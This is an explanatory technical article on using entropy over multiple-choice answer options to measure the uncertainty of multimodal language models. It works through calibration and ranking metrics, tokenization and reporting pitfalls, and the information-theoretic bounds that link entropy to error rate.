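# Entropy over answer options as a measure of uncertainty in multimodal models

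## Multiple-choice questions, option probabilities and what makes an uncertainty score good

Option entropy measures a language model's uncertainty among the listed answers to a multiple-choice question. The model gives each option label (A, B, C and so on) a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The entropy of those probabilities is a single number, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the scores when it answers.

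Researchers are interested in uncertainty scores because multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. If a score reliably rose when an answer was wrong, a hospital could send the doubtful X-rays to a radiologist and accept the model's answers on the rest. How well option entropy can identify wrong answers is hard to establish, partly because few studies test that exact measure. Most test a related one: the entropy over the model's whole vocabulary, the probability of the chosen label, or the agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

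### From an image to a probability for each option

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector, a long list of numbers. A multimodal model also has to turn images into vectors. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family, a vision encoder converts the image into a grid of features, and a small network then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The encoder in Gemma 3, another open model, splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches down to 256 visual tokens, which are placed in the prompt (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The language model can then process the image and text together. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors in Qwen2.5-VL enter the context "like the embedding of any other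 token", where an embedding is a token's vector.

The image and question pass through the model's layers, which produce a vector at the last position that depends on the whole input. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives one raw score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is three points higher is about 20 times as probable.

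One question in ScienceQA, a collection of school science problems, comes with an image of a saddle-billed stork. The task is to choose which other bird has a neck adapted for hunting while the rest of its body keeps still. Option A is the northern pintail, and option B is the black-headed heron. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the next token should be a letter. The evaluator compares the logits of A and B at that position, ignores the rest of the vocabulary and takes the option with the higher logit as the model's answer. If B's logit is higher by 2, a softmax over the two options gives the heron a probability of 88%. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), which deals with text-only models, describes the general method, in which each candidate answer gets a letter and the probability of the letter is used as the probability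 of the answer.

Some studies let the model write its answer and then extract the letter from the text. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) asked twelve image-reading models to put the chosen letter in square brackets. They used a second language model to find the letter in answers that didn't follow this format, which made up at most 4.8% of the total.

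### How the benchmarks differ

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) assembled ScienceQA from 21,208 questions for school grades 1 to 12, just under half of them with an image. A little over half the questions have two options, most of the others have three or four, and fewer than one in a hundred have five. Random guessing therefore scores 39.8%. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) used image questions from ScienceQA to compare uncertainty scores on twelve models. Those questions have two to four options.

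*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is harder, with 11,550 questions in 30 subjects from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, 94% of them multiple choice. These usually have four options, but the 825 questions Seifi and colleagues selected have from two to nine. Guessing scores 22.1% on MMMU's validation set.

Text-only models could answer some MMMU questions without the picture. When asked for the five stages of a viral infection in a figure, Llama-3-70B replied that it could not see the image, then chose the right option from the standard order of the stages. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) removed the questions that at least three of four text-only models usually got right, and added wrong options to bring the list up to ten. On the remaining 1,730 questions, the longer lists lowered the accuracy of guessing from 24.9% to 12.8% and that of GPT-4o, then a leading model,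 from 64.7% to 54.0%. A second version presents each question as a screenshot or photograph, so the model has to read the options from the image too.

Both changes matter for uncertainty research. On a question like the one about the virus, a model can be confident and correct without using the image, so low entropy there is not evidence that it perceived the image well. And because the maximum entropy grows with the number of options, raw values from two-option and ten-option questions are not directly comparable.

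### What a fixed list offers and what it leaves out

Researchers like multiple-choice questions because the answers can be graded unambiguously. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them with text-only models partly because each answer is plainly right or wrong, whereas automatic measures for grading free text often disagree. Confidence is also easy to define, as the probability of the selected option.

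Wording is another reason to use multiple-choice questions. On an open-ended question, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, argue that showing the model lettered options removes this ambiguity, and that having one token per option helps. The spread of probability over A, B and C then depends less on phrasing, though it can still reflect selection bias, a preference for certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content.

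The main drawback is that the probabilities are only relative to the other options. They have to add up to one, so the least bad of four bad options can still get 90%. Fazla and colleagues chose multiple choice for its clear ground truth, but note that clinical practice routinely violates its assumptions, since questions can be ambiguous and the right answer may not be on the list.

Seifi and colleagues think the multiple-choice format also pushes models to commit to an answer. When told to answer "UNKNOWN" if uncertain, their models did so on 4.8% of ScienceQA questions and 6.2% of MMMU questions, compared with 16.8% on MM-Vet, a benchmark that asks for short answers in the model's own words. The benchmarks also differ in their questions, so the comparison can at most suggest that the format is responsible.

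### Entropy and two coins

Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.3 bits, but tails is rare, so the average is only 0.47 bits. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the answer options. Four equally likely options have an entropy of two bits, and the value falls as one option becomes more probable than the others, regardless of which option it is. On a two-option question, a model that puts 90% on the wrong answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as one that puts 90% on the right answer. Researchers therefore have to use data to establish any link between entropy and error.

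### Ranking quality and calibration

An uncertainty score can be good in two separate ways. It ranks answers well if it gives wrong answers higher values than right ones. A score expressed as a probability can also be well calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. For example, of a hundred answers given 80% confidence, eighty should be right.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Its top-option probability, the probability of the option it chose, is 0.98 on each right answer and 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91 on the three wrong ones. These probabilities rank the answers perfectly, since every wrong answer has a lower probability than every right one. But they are much too high, averaging 96% when the model's accuracy is 70%.

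The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers that a threshold catches against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, for every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half. The example has 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer has the higher score in all of them, so the AUROC is 1. Random scores would average 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would not change it.

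For calibration the common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main yardstick. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

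With ten bins of equal width, all ten answers fall into the top bin and the ECE is 0.26. Kadavath and colleagues instead use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which in this example puts one answer in each bin and gives an ECE of 0.29. ECE values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the binning is the same.

The Brier score, which requires no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score depends on both ranking and calibration. The example's score is 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 that would result from stating 50% for every answer.

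Coverage at a fixed error rate is the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate within a set limit, if it skips the questions it is most uncertain about. Of the common measures, this is closest to how people would use an uncertainty score. With a limit of 20%, the model in the example can answer eight questions, one of them wrongly; answering a ninth would raise its error rate to 22%. Seifi and colleagues show that with accuracy a and error limit r, even a perfect ranking covers at most a/(1 − r) of the questions, which is 87.5% in the example. Coverage therefore depends heavily on accuracy. Across their twelve models, average AUROC varied only from 0.67 to 0.75, while coverage at 20% error ranged from 0.20 to 0.61, largely because some models were right more often.

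It helps to set the example beside a score that says 70% for every answer.

| Measure | Top-option probability | Flat 70% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ECE, equal-width bins (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Coverage at 20% error (higher is better) | 80% | 0% |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. It even has the better Brier score. Calibration and ranking can also differ in real models. Fazla and colleagues tested models on medical images, using the negative logarithm of the chosen label's probability as the uncertainty score. This score ranked answers about equally well for GPT-4.1-Mini and LLaVA-OV-8B (AUROC 0.642 and 0.636), but the ECE was 0.40 for GPT-4.1-Mini and 0.20 for LLaVA-OV-8B.

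ECE and the Brier score evaluate probabilities, so they apply to entropy only after someone has fitted a conversion from entropy to error probability. An entropy of 0.8 bits does not by itself correspond to a particular error rate. Seifi and colleagues fitted a conversion for each of their uncertainty scores on a small calibration sample. Every method then had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, no better than a constant guess at the error rate, but the methods still ranked much the same by Brier score as by AUROC.

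### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used softmax probabilities to measure uncertainty before multimodal chat models existed. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the top softmax probability as a simple baseline for detecting a classifier's errors. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even though the classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91%. They concluded that these probabilities are misleading as measures of confidence but work well for comparing predictions.

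In a footnote, they mention also trying the divergence of the softmax distribution from a uniform one as a score. Its AUROC values closely tracked those of the top probability. For a fixed number of classes, this divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, so they had already tested a version of entropy over a fixed list in 2016, for classifiers.

Guo and colleagues then showed that an accurate modern image network could be much more overconfident than a small older one. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested text-only language models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Somewhat surprisingly, given the earlier result, the largest models' letter probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Models with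 further training on human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but dividing their logits by a constant "temperature" of 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three different tests.

Later text-only models vary widely in calibration. Zhou and colleagues measured the probability of the chosen option in eight model families and found an expected calibration error (ECE) on English questions of 4.6% for LLaMA3 and 28.7% for Olmo3, so anyone who wants to read an option's probability as its chance of being correct has to check the particular model first.

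## Computing option entropy step by step

For a question with K options, the steps for computing option entropy are:

1. Build a prompt from the image, the question and the lettered options, and end it where the answer letter should come next, for example after "Answer:".
2. Run the model once on this prompt (a forward pass). The model doesn't need to write anything.
3. At the last position, read the logits of the K option labels, z₁ to z_K, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.
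4. Apply the softmax to those K logits alone: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ).
5. Compute the entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
6. Divide H by ln K to get the normalised option entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.

| Option | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p | Surprise −ln p | p × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20.09 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
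| C | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 | 2.88 | 0.16 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 29.49 | 1.00 | | 0.82 |

The entropy is 0.82 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Four equally likely options would have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and dividing by this maximum gives a normalised option entropy of 0.59. B, with a probability of 25%, contributes more to the total than A because it is both fairly likely and fairly surprising.

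The same calculation works for other fixed lists of answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to the labels SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NEUTRAL. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) likens this kind of calculation to a forced-choice experiment, in which people must pick one of the listed answers. Papers differ less in the formula than in how they apply it, and some of those differences change the result a great deal.

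### Getting to the letter

Step 1 assumes that the next token is the option letter. One way to arrange this is to write the start of the model's reply in advance. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of text-only models, began its chat models' replies with "Answer:", so the next token to predict was the letter.

The other way is to ask for a bare letter and look at what the model writes. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, tested 18 image-reading models and ended every prompt with "Only respond with the option letter". They took the log-probabilities of the letters from the output. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so a softmax over the options gives the same result with log-probabilities as with logits.

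*Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may reply with more than the letter, such as "B. Columbia". The model is then nearly certain of the tokens after the letter, so averaging over the whole reply makes it look more confident than it was about the letter. If a model is about to write "(B)", the next token may be an opening bracket whichever option it prefers, in which case the evaluator has to read the letters' logits one position later.

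### Units and the number of options

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is in bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the example's 0.82 nats are 1.19 bits. The normalised value is 0.59 in either unit, as long as the entropy and the maximum entropy it is divided by use the same logarithm base.

A raw entropy value is hard to interpret without its unit and the number of options. Azad and colleagues report an average entropy of 1.456 for Qwen 2.5 VL 3B on WorldMedQA-V, a set of medical image questions, and this value could be in nats or bits. If every question had four options, it would have to be in bits, because the maximum would be 1.386 nats or 2 bits. Azad and colleagues describe their method using four option letters, A to D, but at least some questions must have had more options. The paper also reports prediction sets, which are sets of options built to contain the right answer 90% of the time,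 and on WorldMedQA-V these average more than five options for some models.

Thresholds have the same problem. *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) has a text-only model answer a question again if its first answer was too uncertain. For questions with ten options, one trigger is an option entropy above 0.8 nats, or 35% of the maximum. The same share for four options would be 0.48 nats. The paper's threshold is instead 0.78 nats, or 56% of the maximum, which lets through much more uncertain answers.

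Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1 on every question, but its value for the same split of probability depends on the number of options. If a model divides its probability evenly between two options and gives the others none, its normalised entropy is 1 on a two-option question, 0.5 on a four-option question and 0.30 on a ten-option question. On a benchmark such as ScienceQA, where the number of options varies, K has to be the number of options in each question, not the largest number in the benchmark.

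### With or without a leading space

Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have two tokens for each capital letter, one with a space before it and one without. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The two tokens have separate logits, so an evaluator has to choose which to read.

Evaluators commonly read the probability of each option letter either with or without a leading space. Some end the prompt with "Answer:" and a space, then read the bare letter, on the grounds that the same token appears in the prompt's list of options, as in "D. Oxide". Others end the prompt at the colon and read the letter together with its space, which is how the tokenizer would normally split "Answer: D".

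*Mind the Gap* compared the two on 15 text-only models with up to 72 billion parameters. The main test was MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers measured accuracy and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins.

Reading the letter together with its space raised accuracy on MMLU for all 15 models. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points and were statistically significant for 13 models. ECE fell for 12 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 10 of them.

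| Model | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter | ECE, bare letter | ECE, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The choice also changed which model ranked first, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the bare letter to Qwen 2.5 72B with the space included. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 2.5-point gain was larger than the effect of shuffling the options, which varied accuracy by about one point across five random orders. The gain persisted with five worked examples in the prompt, and in tests in Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese. When the model reasoned before answering, the accuracy gain shrank to a non-significant 0.5 points, though ECE still fell from 6.4% to 3.8%.

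The largest accuracy gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The results table lists it under TruthfulQA, with accuracy rising from 63.3% to 75.0%, but the paper's text attributes it to the HellaSwag benchmark. Using numbers as option labels avoided the tokenization issue entirely for Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokenizer always splits the space from the digit.

The study measured calibration of the top-option probability and did not report entropy. But entropy is computed from the same probabilities, so a choice that shifts them this much will usually shift entropy too. Multimodal models face the same choice, since many are built on language models from these families, but the size of the effect in them remains an open question. An evaluator could also add the probabilities of both variants of each letter before renormalising, which avoids the choice but gives a third set of numbers.

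### Labels that share a first token

Labels longer than a single letter may start with the same token, and then the logits at the first position can't separate them.

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) studied how language models revise their stance on health claims after seeing conflicting evidence. In a text-only task, the models chose from a seven-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". For two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also computed the entropy over the seven stances. Because both ends of the scale begin with the token "Strongly", they multiplied the probability of "Strongly" by the probability that "Agree" or "Disagree" comes next. They then rescaled the seven probabilities to add up to one, computed the entropy in bits and divided it by log₂ 7.

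The second probability is valid only if the preceding token is "Strongly". If the model wrote "Neutral" instead, the logits at the next position are conditioned on "Neutral", so the evaluator needs an extra run with "Strongly" in its place.

Qi and Lerman found that the normalised entropy had a floor of about 0.35 in both models. They attribute it to tokenization, arguing that some probability remains on the other six stances even when a model is fully committed to one. That would take a lot of leftover probability, about 15% if it were spread evenly over the six and more otherwise.

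Another possible explanation is that "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" share the token "Strongly". If each label received that token's whole probability, a model that chose "Strongly" would appear evenly split between the two. An even split has an entropy of exactly one bit, and one bit divided by log₂ 7 is 0.356. This would fit Qwen's results, which stay near 0.36 on clearly false claims, where "Strongly Disagree" is the obvious answer. This is only a guess, and Llama's results don't fit any floor, since its entropy was near zero on three claims before it saw the conflicting evidence. Either way, a floor like this would make a confident model look uncertain, and lettering the seven stances A to G would remove the shared token.

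### Probability outside the options

The softmax in step 4 discards how much probability the labels had in the full vocabulary. Suppose the four labels in the worked example hold 60% of the full probability, and words that could begin a sentence, such as "The", hold the rest. The option entropy is 0.82 nats, and it would be the same if the labels held 99% or 1% in the same proportions. At 1%, the model was almost certainly about to write something other than a letter, perhaps that the image was too blurred to read, but the option entropy would not show this.

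Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used language models without chat fine-tuning because, they note, fine-tuning can lead a model to put probability on tokens unrelated to the correct answer. Most multimodal models in use have had such fine-tuning, so it is worth checking how much probability the labels hold. When the full logits are available, this requires no extra model run, only a softmax over the whole vocabulary and a sum of the labels' probabilities.

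Some companies' interfaces return only the most probable tokens. Sun received the top 20 log-probabilities at each position from DeepSeek-v3.2, a text model, and rescaled the probabilities of the ten option letters to add up to one. This is accurate when the letters have nearly all the probability, because a letter missing from the list can't be more probable than the twentieth token. It is inaccurate when other tokens take up much of the probability and push letters off the list.

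If the interface returned only A and B from the worked example, their rescaled probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy would drop from 0.82 to 0.58 nats. The normalised entropy would be 0.42 if the evaluator still divided by ln 4, or 0.84 if they divided by ln 2 because only two options were visible, compared with a true value of 0.59. If the interface returned only one letter, the entropy would be zero. Evaluators can check for this problem by computing the entropy twice, first giving the missing letters zero probability and then giving each the probability of the last token returned. If the two results differ much, the interface doesn't return enough tokens for that question.

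### Three quantities that share a name

Papers use "entropy" or "answer entropy" for at least three quantities that a reader could mistake for one another.

| Quantity | What the probabilities add up over | Runs of the model | Maximum | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option entropy | The K option labels | 1 | ln K | Preferences for certain labels |
| Full-vocabulary entropy at the answer position | Every token in the vocabulary | 1 | 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens | Other ways to begin the reply |
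| Entropy over option texts | The K options written out in full | Up to K | ln K | Length and wording of the options |

Full-vocabulary entropy skips the restriction to the labels. If the labels together hold a share m of the probability, the two entropies are related as follows:

full-vocabulary entropy = entropy of the split between m and 1 − m + m × option entropy + (1 − m) × entropy among the other tokens

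In the example with m = 0.6, the first term is 0.67 nats and the second is 0.49. If the other 40% of the probability is all on the word "The", the last term is zero and the total entropy is 1.17 nats. If it is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the total is 3.93 nats. The option entropy is 0.82 nats in both cases. The total is close to the option entropy only when the chosen label tokens hold nearly all the probability.

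Seifi and colleagues used full-vocabulary entropy, taking either its average or its highest value over the tokens of the reply. They also tested a method in which the model is given its own answer and classifies it as (A) true or (B) false, with a softmax over only those two options. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) also averages next-token entropy over all the tokens of the answer. *Don't Blink* (2026) takes the 20 most probable tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one and computes the entropy in bits. These 20 tokens may leave out some option labels and include many tokens that are not labels.

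Tu and colleagues divided full-vocabulary entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 32,000 tokens for LLaVA-V1.5-7B and 257,000 for PaliGemma-3B. With all the probability on the four labels, the worked example would score 0.08 on the first model and 0.07 on the second, compared with a normalised option entropy of 0.59. Even a four-way tie would score only 0.13 and 0.11. The researchers wanted to predict, without labelled data, which models were more accurate. On most benchmarks, entropy was a worse predictor than the negative log-likelihood of the chosen tokens. They suspect the differing vocabularies are part of the reason and suggest limiting the calculation to a predefined set of tokens. On multiple-choice questions, using the option labels as that set would give option entropy.

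Entropy over option texts uses the probability the model assigns to each answer's wording rather than its letter. In *Probing the Effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Jha, Mirza and colleagues (2025) computed it for the multimodal model InternVL3-14B on 50 questions about spatial relations. They were testing whether extra, computer-generated views of a scene reduced the model's uncertainty. For each option, they fed the model the images, the question, "Answer:" and the option's full text, a technique known as teacher forcing. They then summed the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, applied a softmax to the totals and computed the entropy.

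The model's logits at each position score the next token, so a token's log-probability has to come from the position before it. Jha and colleagues' pseudo-code instead pairs each token with the logits at its own position, so copying it literally would produce the wrong log-probabilities.

Adding up log-probabilities favours short options, since every extra token lowers the total. Suppose one option is a single token with a log-probability of −1, and another has four tokens with −0.5 each. The totals are −1 and −2, so the short option scores higher. Length normalisation divides each total by the number of tokens, which gives −1 and −0.5, so the long option then scores higher.

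Length normalisation can also change the entropy greatly when all the options have the same length. Take four options of five tokens each, with total log-probabilities of −5, −10, −10 and −10. A softmax over these totals gives the first option 98% of the probability, and the normalised entropy is 0.09. Dividing the totals by five gives −1, −2, −2 and −2, so the first option gets 48% and the normalised entropy is 0.91. Both calculations use the same model predictions. Jha and colleagues did not normalise for length. Neither version is wrong, but their values can't be compared with each other or with option entropy.

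A fourth calculation needs no logits. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) has a model answer the same question repeatedly and computes entropy from how often it picks each option. If the model replies with only a letter, these frequencies approach its option probabilities as the number of samples grows. The measure is coarse when there are few samples. With ten answers, the smallest possible value above zero is 0.47 bits, from a nine-to-one split.

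### What a paper has to state

To let someone else reproduce an option entropy, a paper needs to give:

- the model version and the full prompt, including any text placed at the start of the reply and the size at which the model received the image;
- the position of the logits and the exact label tokens, with or without a space, plus the rule for labels of more than one token;
- the set of tokens in the softmax, and its temperature, since a higher temperature raises the entropy;
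- the base of the logarithm, the number of options, and whether the entropy was divided by log K;
- the average share of the full probability that the labels held, and how missing labels were handled if the interface returned only some tokens.

It should also say whether the answers and the logits came from the same run. Qi and Lerman generated Llama's answers with one program and extracted its logits with another. The two programs agreed on the most common stance in 47 of the 50 cases checked.

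For the worked example, one sentence can report most of these details: "We applied a softmax at temperature 1 to the logits of ' A', ' B', ' C' and ' D' at the first position after 'Answer:', computed the entropy in nats, and divided it by ln 4; these four tokens held 97% of the full-vocabulary probability on average."

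## What the mathematics allows the number to show

Some limits of option entropy follow from its definition, so better models or larger benchmarks cannot remove them. Other properties, including the bounds that link entropy to the error rate, hold only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

### A choice among the listed options only

The softmax over options gives each option's probability conditional on the model choosing one of the listed options. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every option logit leaves them unchanged. The worked example's logits of 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 give the same probabilities as −7, −8, −9.5 and −11, and the same entropy of 0.82 nats. If every option fits an image badly and all four logits fall by the same amount, the entropy does not change.

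Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 95% chance that the correct diagnosis is missing from a list of four, and gives the listed diagnoses 4%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 80%, 10%, 6% and 4%, with an entropy of 0.71 nats. A second doctor who is certain that the correct diagnosis is on the list could give the four diagnoses those same rescaled probabilities, and the entropy would be the same.

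*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes an imaginary classifier for cats and dogs. A photograph of a cat and a dog together gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a photograph of a cactus gets 0.15 and 0.85. The entropies are 1 bit and 0.61 bits, so by this measure the prediction is less uncertain for the cactus, which fits neither label, than for the photograph that fits both.

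The labels' share of the full-vocabulary probability doesn't reliably show whether any of the options is good, because a model trained on enough multiple-choice questions may answer with a letter however bad the options are. The raw level of the logits isn't a reliable sign either, because adding a constant to every logit also doesn't change the full-vocabulary softmax. Adding a none-of-the-above option changes the set of answers the probabilities are conditioned on, and a later section covers experiments that do this.

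### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in the strict sense that whenever it gives a particular set of option probabilities, each option is right as often as its probability implies. If the model picks the most probable option, its expected accuracy on a question equals that option's probability. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options, which does not affect whether the chosen one is right.

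| Option probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Top-option probability (expected accuracy) | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.81, 0.063, 0.063, 0.063 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same entropy, but the model is right 50% of the time in the first and 81% in the second. The first and third rows have the same expected accuracy but very different entropies. Entropy can also rank two questions in the wrong order. A system that sends high-entropy answers to a person would send the 70% answer (0.94 nats) before the even split (0.69 nats), although the even split is more likely to be wrong.

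How far entropy and top-option probability can disagree depends on how confident the model is. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, give the lowest and highest entropy possible for a given top probability. On a four-option question, an entropy of 0.40 nats puts the top-option probability between 0.86 and 0.91, whereas an entropy of 0.69 nats allows any value from 0.50 to 0.81. If a model is confident on most questions, ranking them by entropy or by top-option probability will give similar results. This may help explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel found so little difference between the two kinds of score in image classifiers.

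When a question has only two options, the top option's probability determines the whole distribution, so entropy, top-option probability and the gap between the two options always rank such questions identically. More than half of ScienceQA's questions have two options, so any difference between these scores on ScienceQA must come from the other questions or from mixing questions with different numbers of options.

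### Choosing between entropy, top probability and margin

If a model is calibrated, the probability it assigns to its top option is exactly the chance that this option is correct. No other score computed from the same option probabilities can separate right from wrong answers better on average, so top-option probability is the best of these scores for deciding whether to accept an answer.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) generalize this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. A system that may skip some questions should answer those with the lowest expected loss, so the right score depends on the loss. If the loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is one minus the top-option probability. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, known as the log loss, the expected loss is the entropy. They tested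 this on forest-cover data with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. Skipping worked best when the score matched the loss, and the match mattered most when the loss was a plain count of errors. They caution that the result depends on the uncertainty values reflecting the true expected loss. When a model's probabilities are wrong, entropy may detect errors better than the top-option probability does, but only testing on data can show whether it does.

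Entropy is more useful when someone will act on the whole list of options. Raising e to the power of the entropy in nats gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. The result is 2 for the first row of the table and 3.5 for the third. Both answers are right half the time, but a radiologist has two candidates to consider when checking the first and four when checking the third.

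The margin, or gap between the top two probabilities, shows how close the model was to choosing another option. In the worked example, A's logit is one point above B's, so any change to the prompt that moves their difference by more than one point in B's favour will change the answer. The margin is therefore a natural way to predict whether an answer will stay the same after a small change of wording. It is a poorer guide to whether the answer is right. In the table, the even split has a margin of zero and is right 50% of the time, while the last row has a margin of 0.20 and is right only 40% of the time.

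### Two bounds on the error rate

Although entropy doesn't determine a calibrated model's error rate, it does confine it to a range. Fano's inequality gives the bottom of the range. With K options, error rate e and average option entropy H, it states that

H ≤ h(e) + e × log(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome that has probability e. The inequality comes from splitting the uncertainty about the right answer into two parts. The first part is whether the chosen option is right, which contributes h(e). If it is wrong, which happens a share e of the time, the second part is which of the other K − 1 options is right, and this can add at most log(K − 1). A high entropy therefore requires a high error rate.

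The Hellman-Raviv bound gives the top of the range, an error rate of half the entropy in bits. For two options, a graph of entropy against error rate shows why. The curve runs from 0 bits at no error to 1 bit at 50% error, and it lies above the straight line between those points. On the line, the entropy in bits is twice the error rate, so on the curve it is at least twice the error rate. The bound also holds for more than two options.

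The first two distributions in the table above have the highest and lowest error rates possible for an entropy of about one bit. The even split has an error rate of 50%, the upper limit given by the Hellman-Raviv bound, and the distribution with 81% on one option has an error rate of 19%, the lower limit given by Fano's inequality.

Above one bit, the Hellman-Raviv bound becomes loose. For ten equally likely options, it allows an error rate of 166%. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, derived an alternative that always stays below 100%:

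e ≤ 1 − 2^(−H), with H in bits

The sum of the squared option probabilities is an average of those probabilities weighted by themselves, so it can't exceed the largest one. It is also at least 2^(−H), because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The largest probability is therefore at least 2^(−H), so the error rate is at most 1 − 2^(−H). For ten equally likely options, this limit is 90%, which is exactly the error rate of guessing.

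For four options, the bounds give these ranges:

| Average entropy (bits) | Normalised option entropy | Lowest error rate (Fano) | Highest (Hellman-Raviv) | Highest (1 − 2^(−H)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7% | 25% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 35% | 75% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

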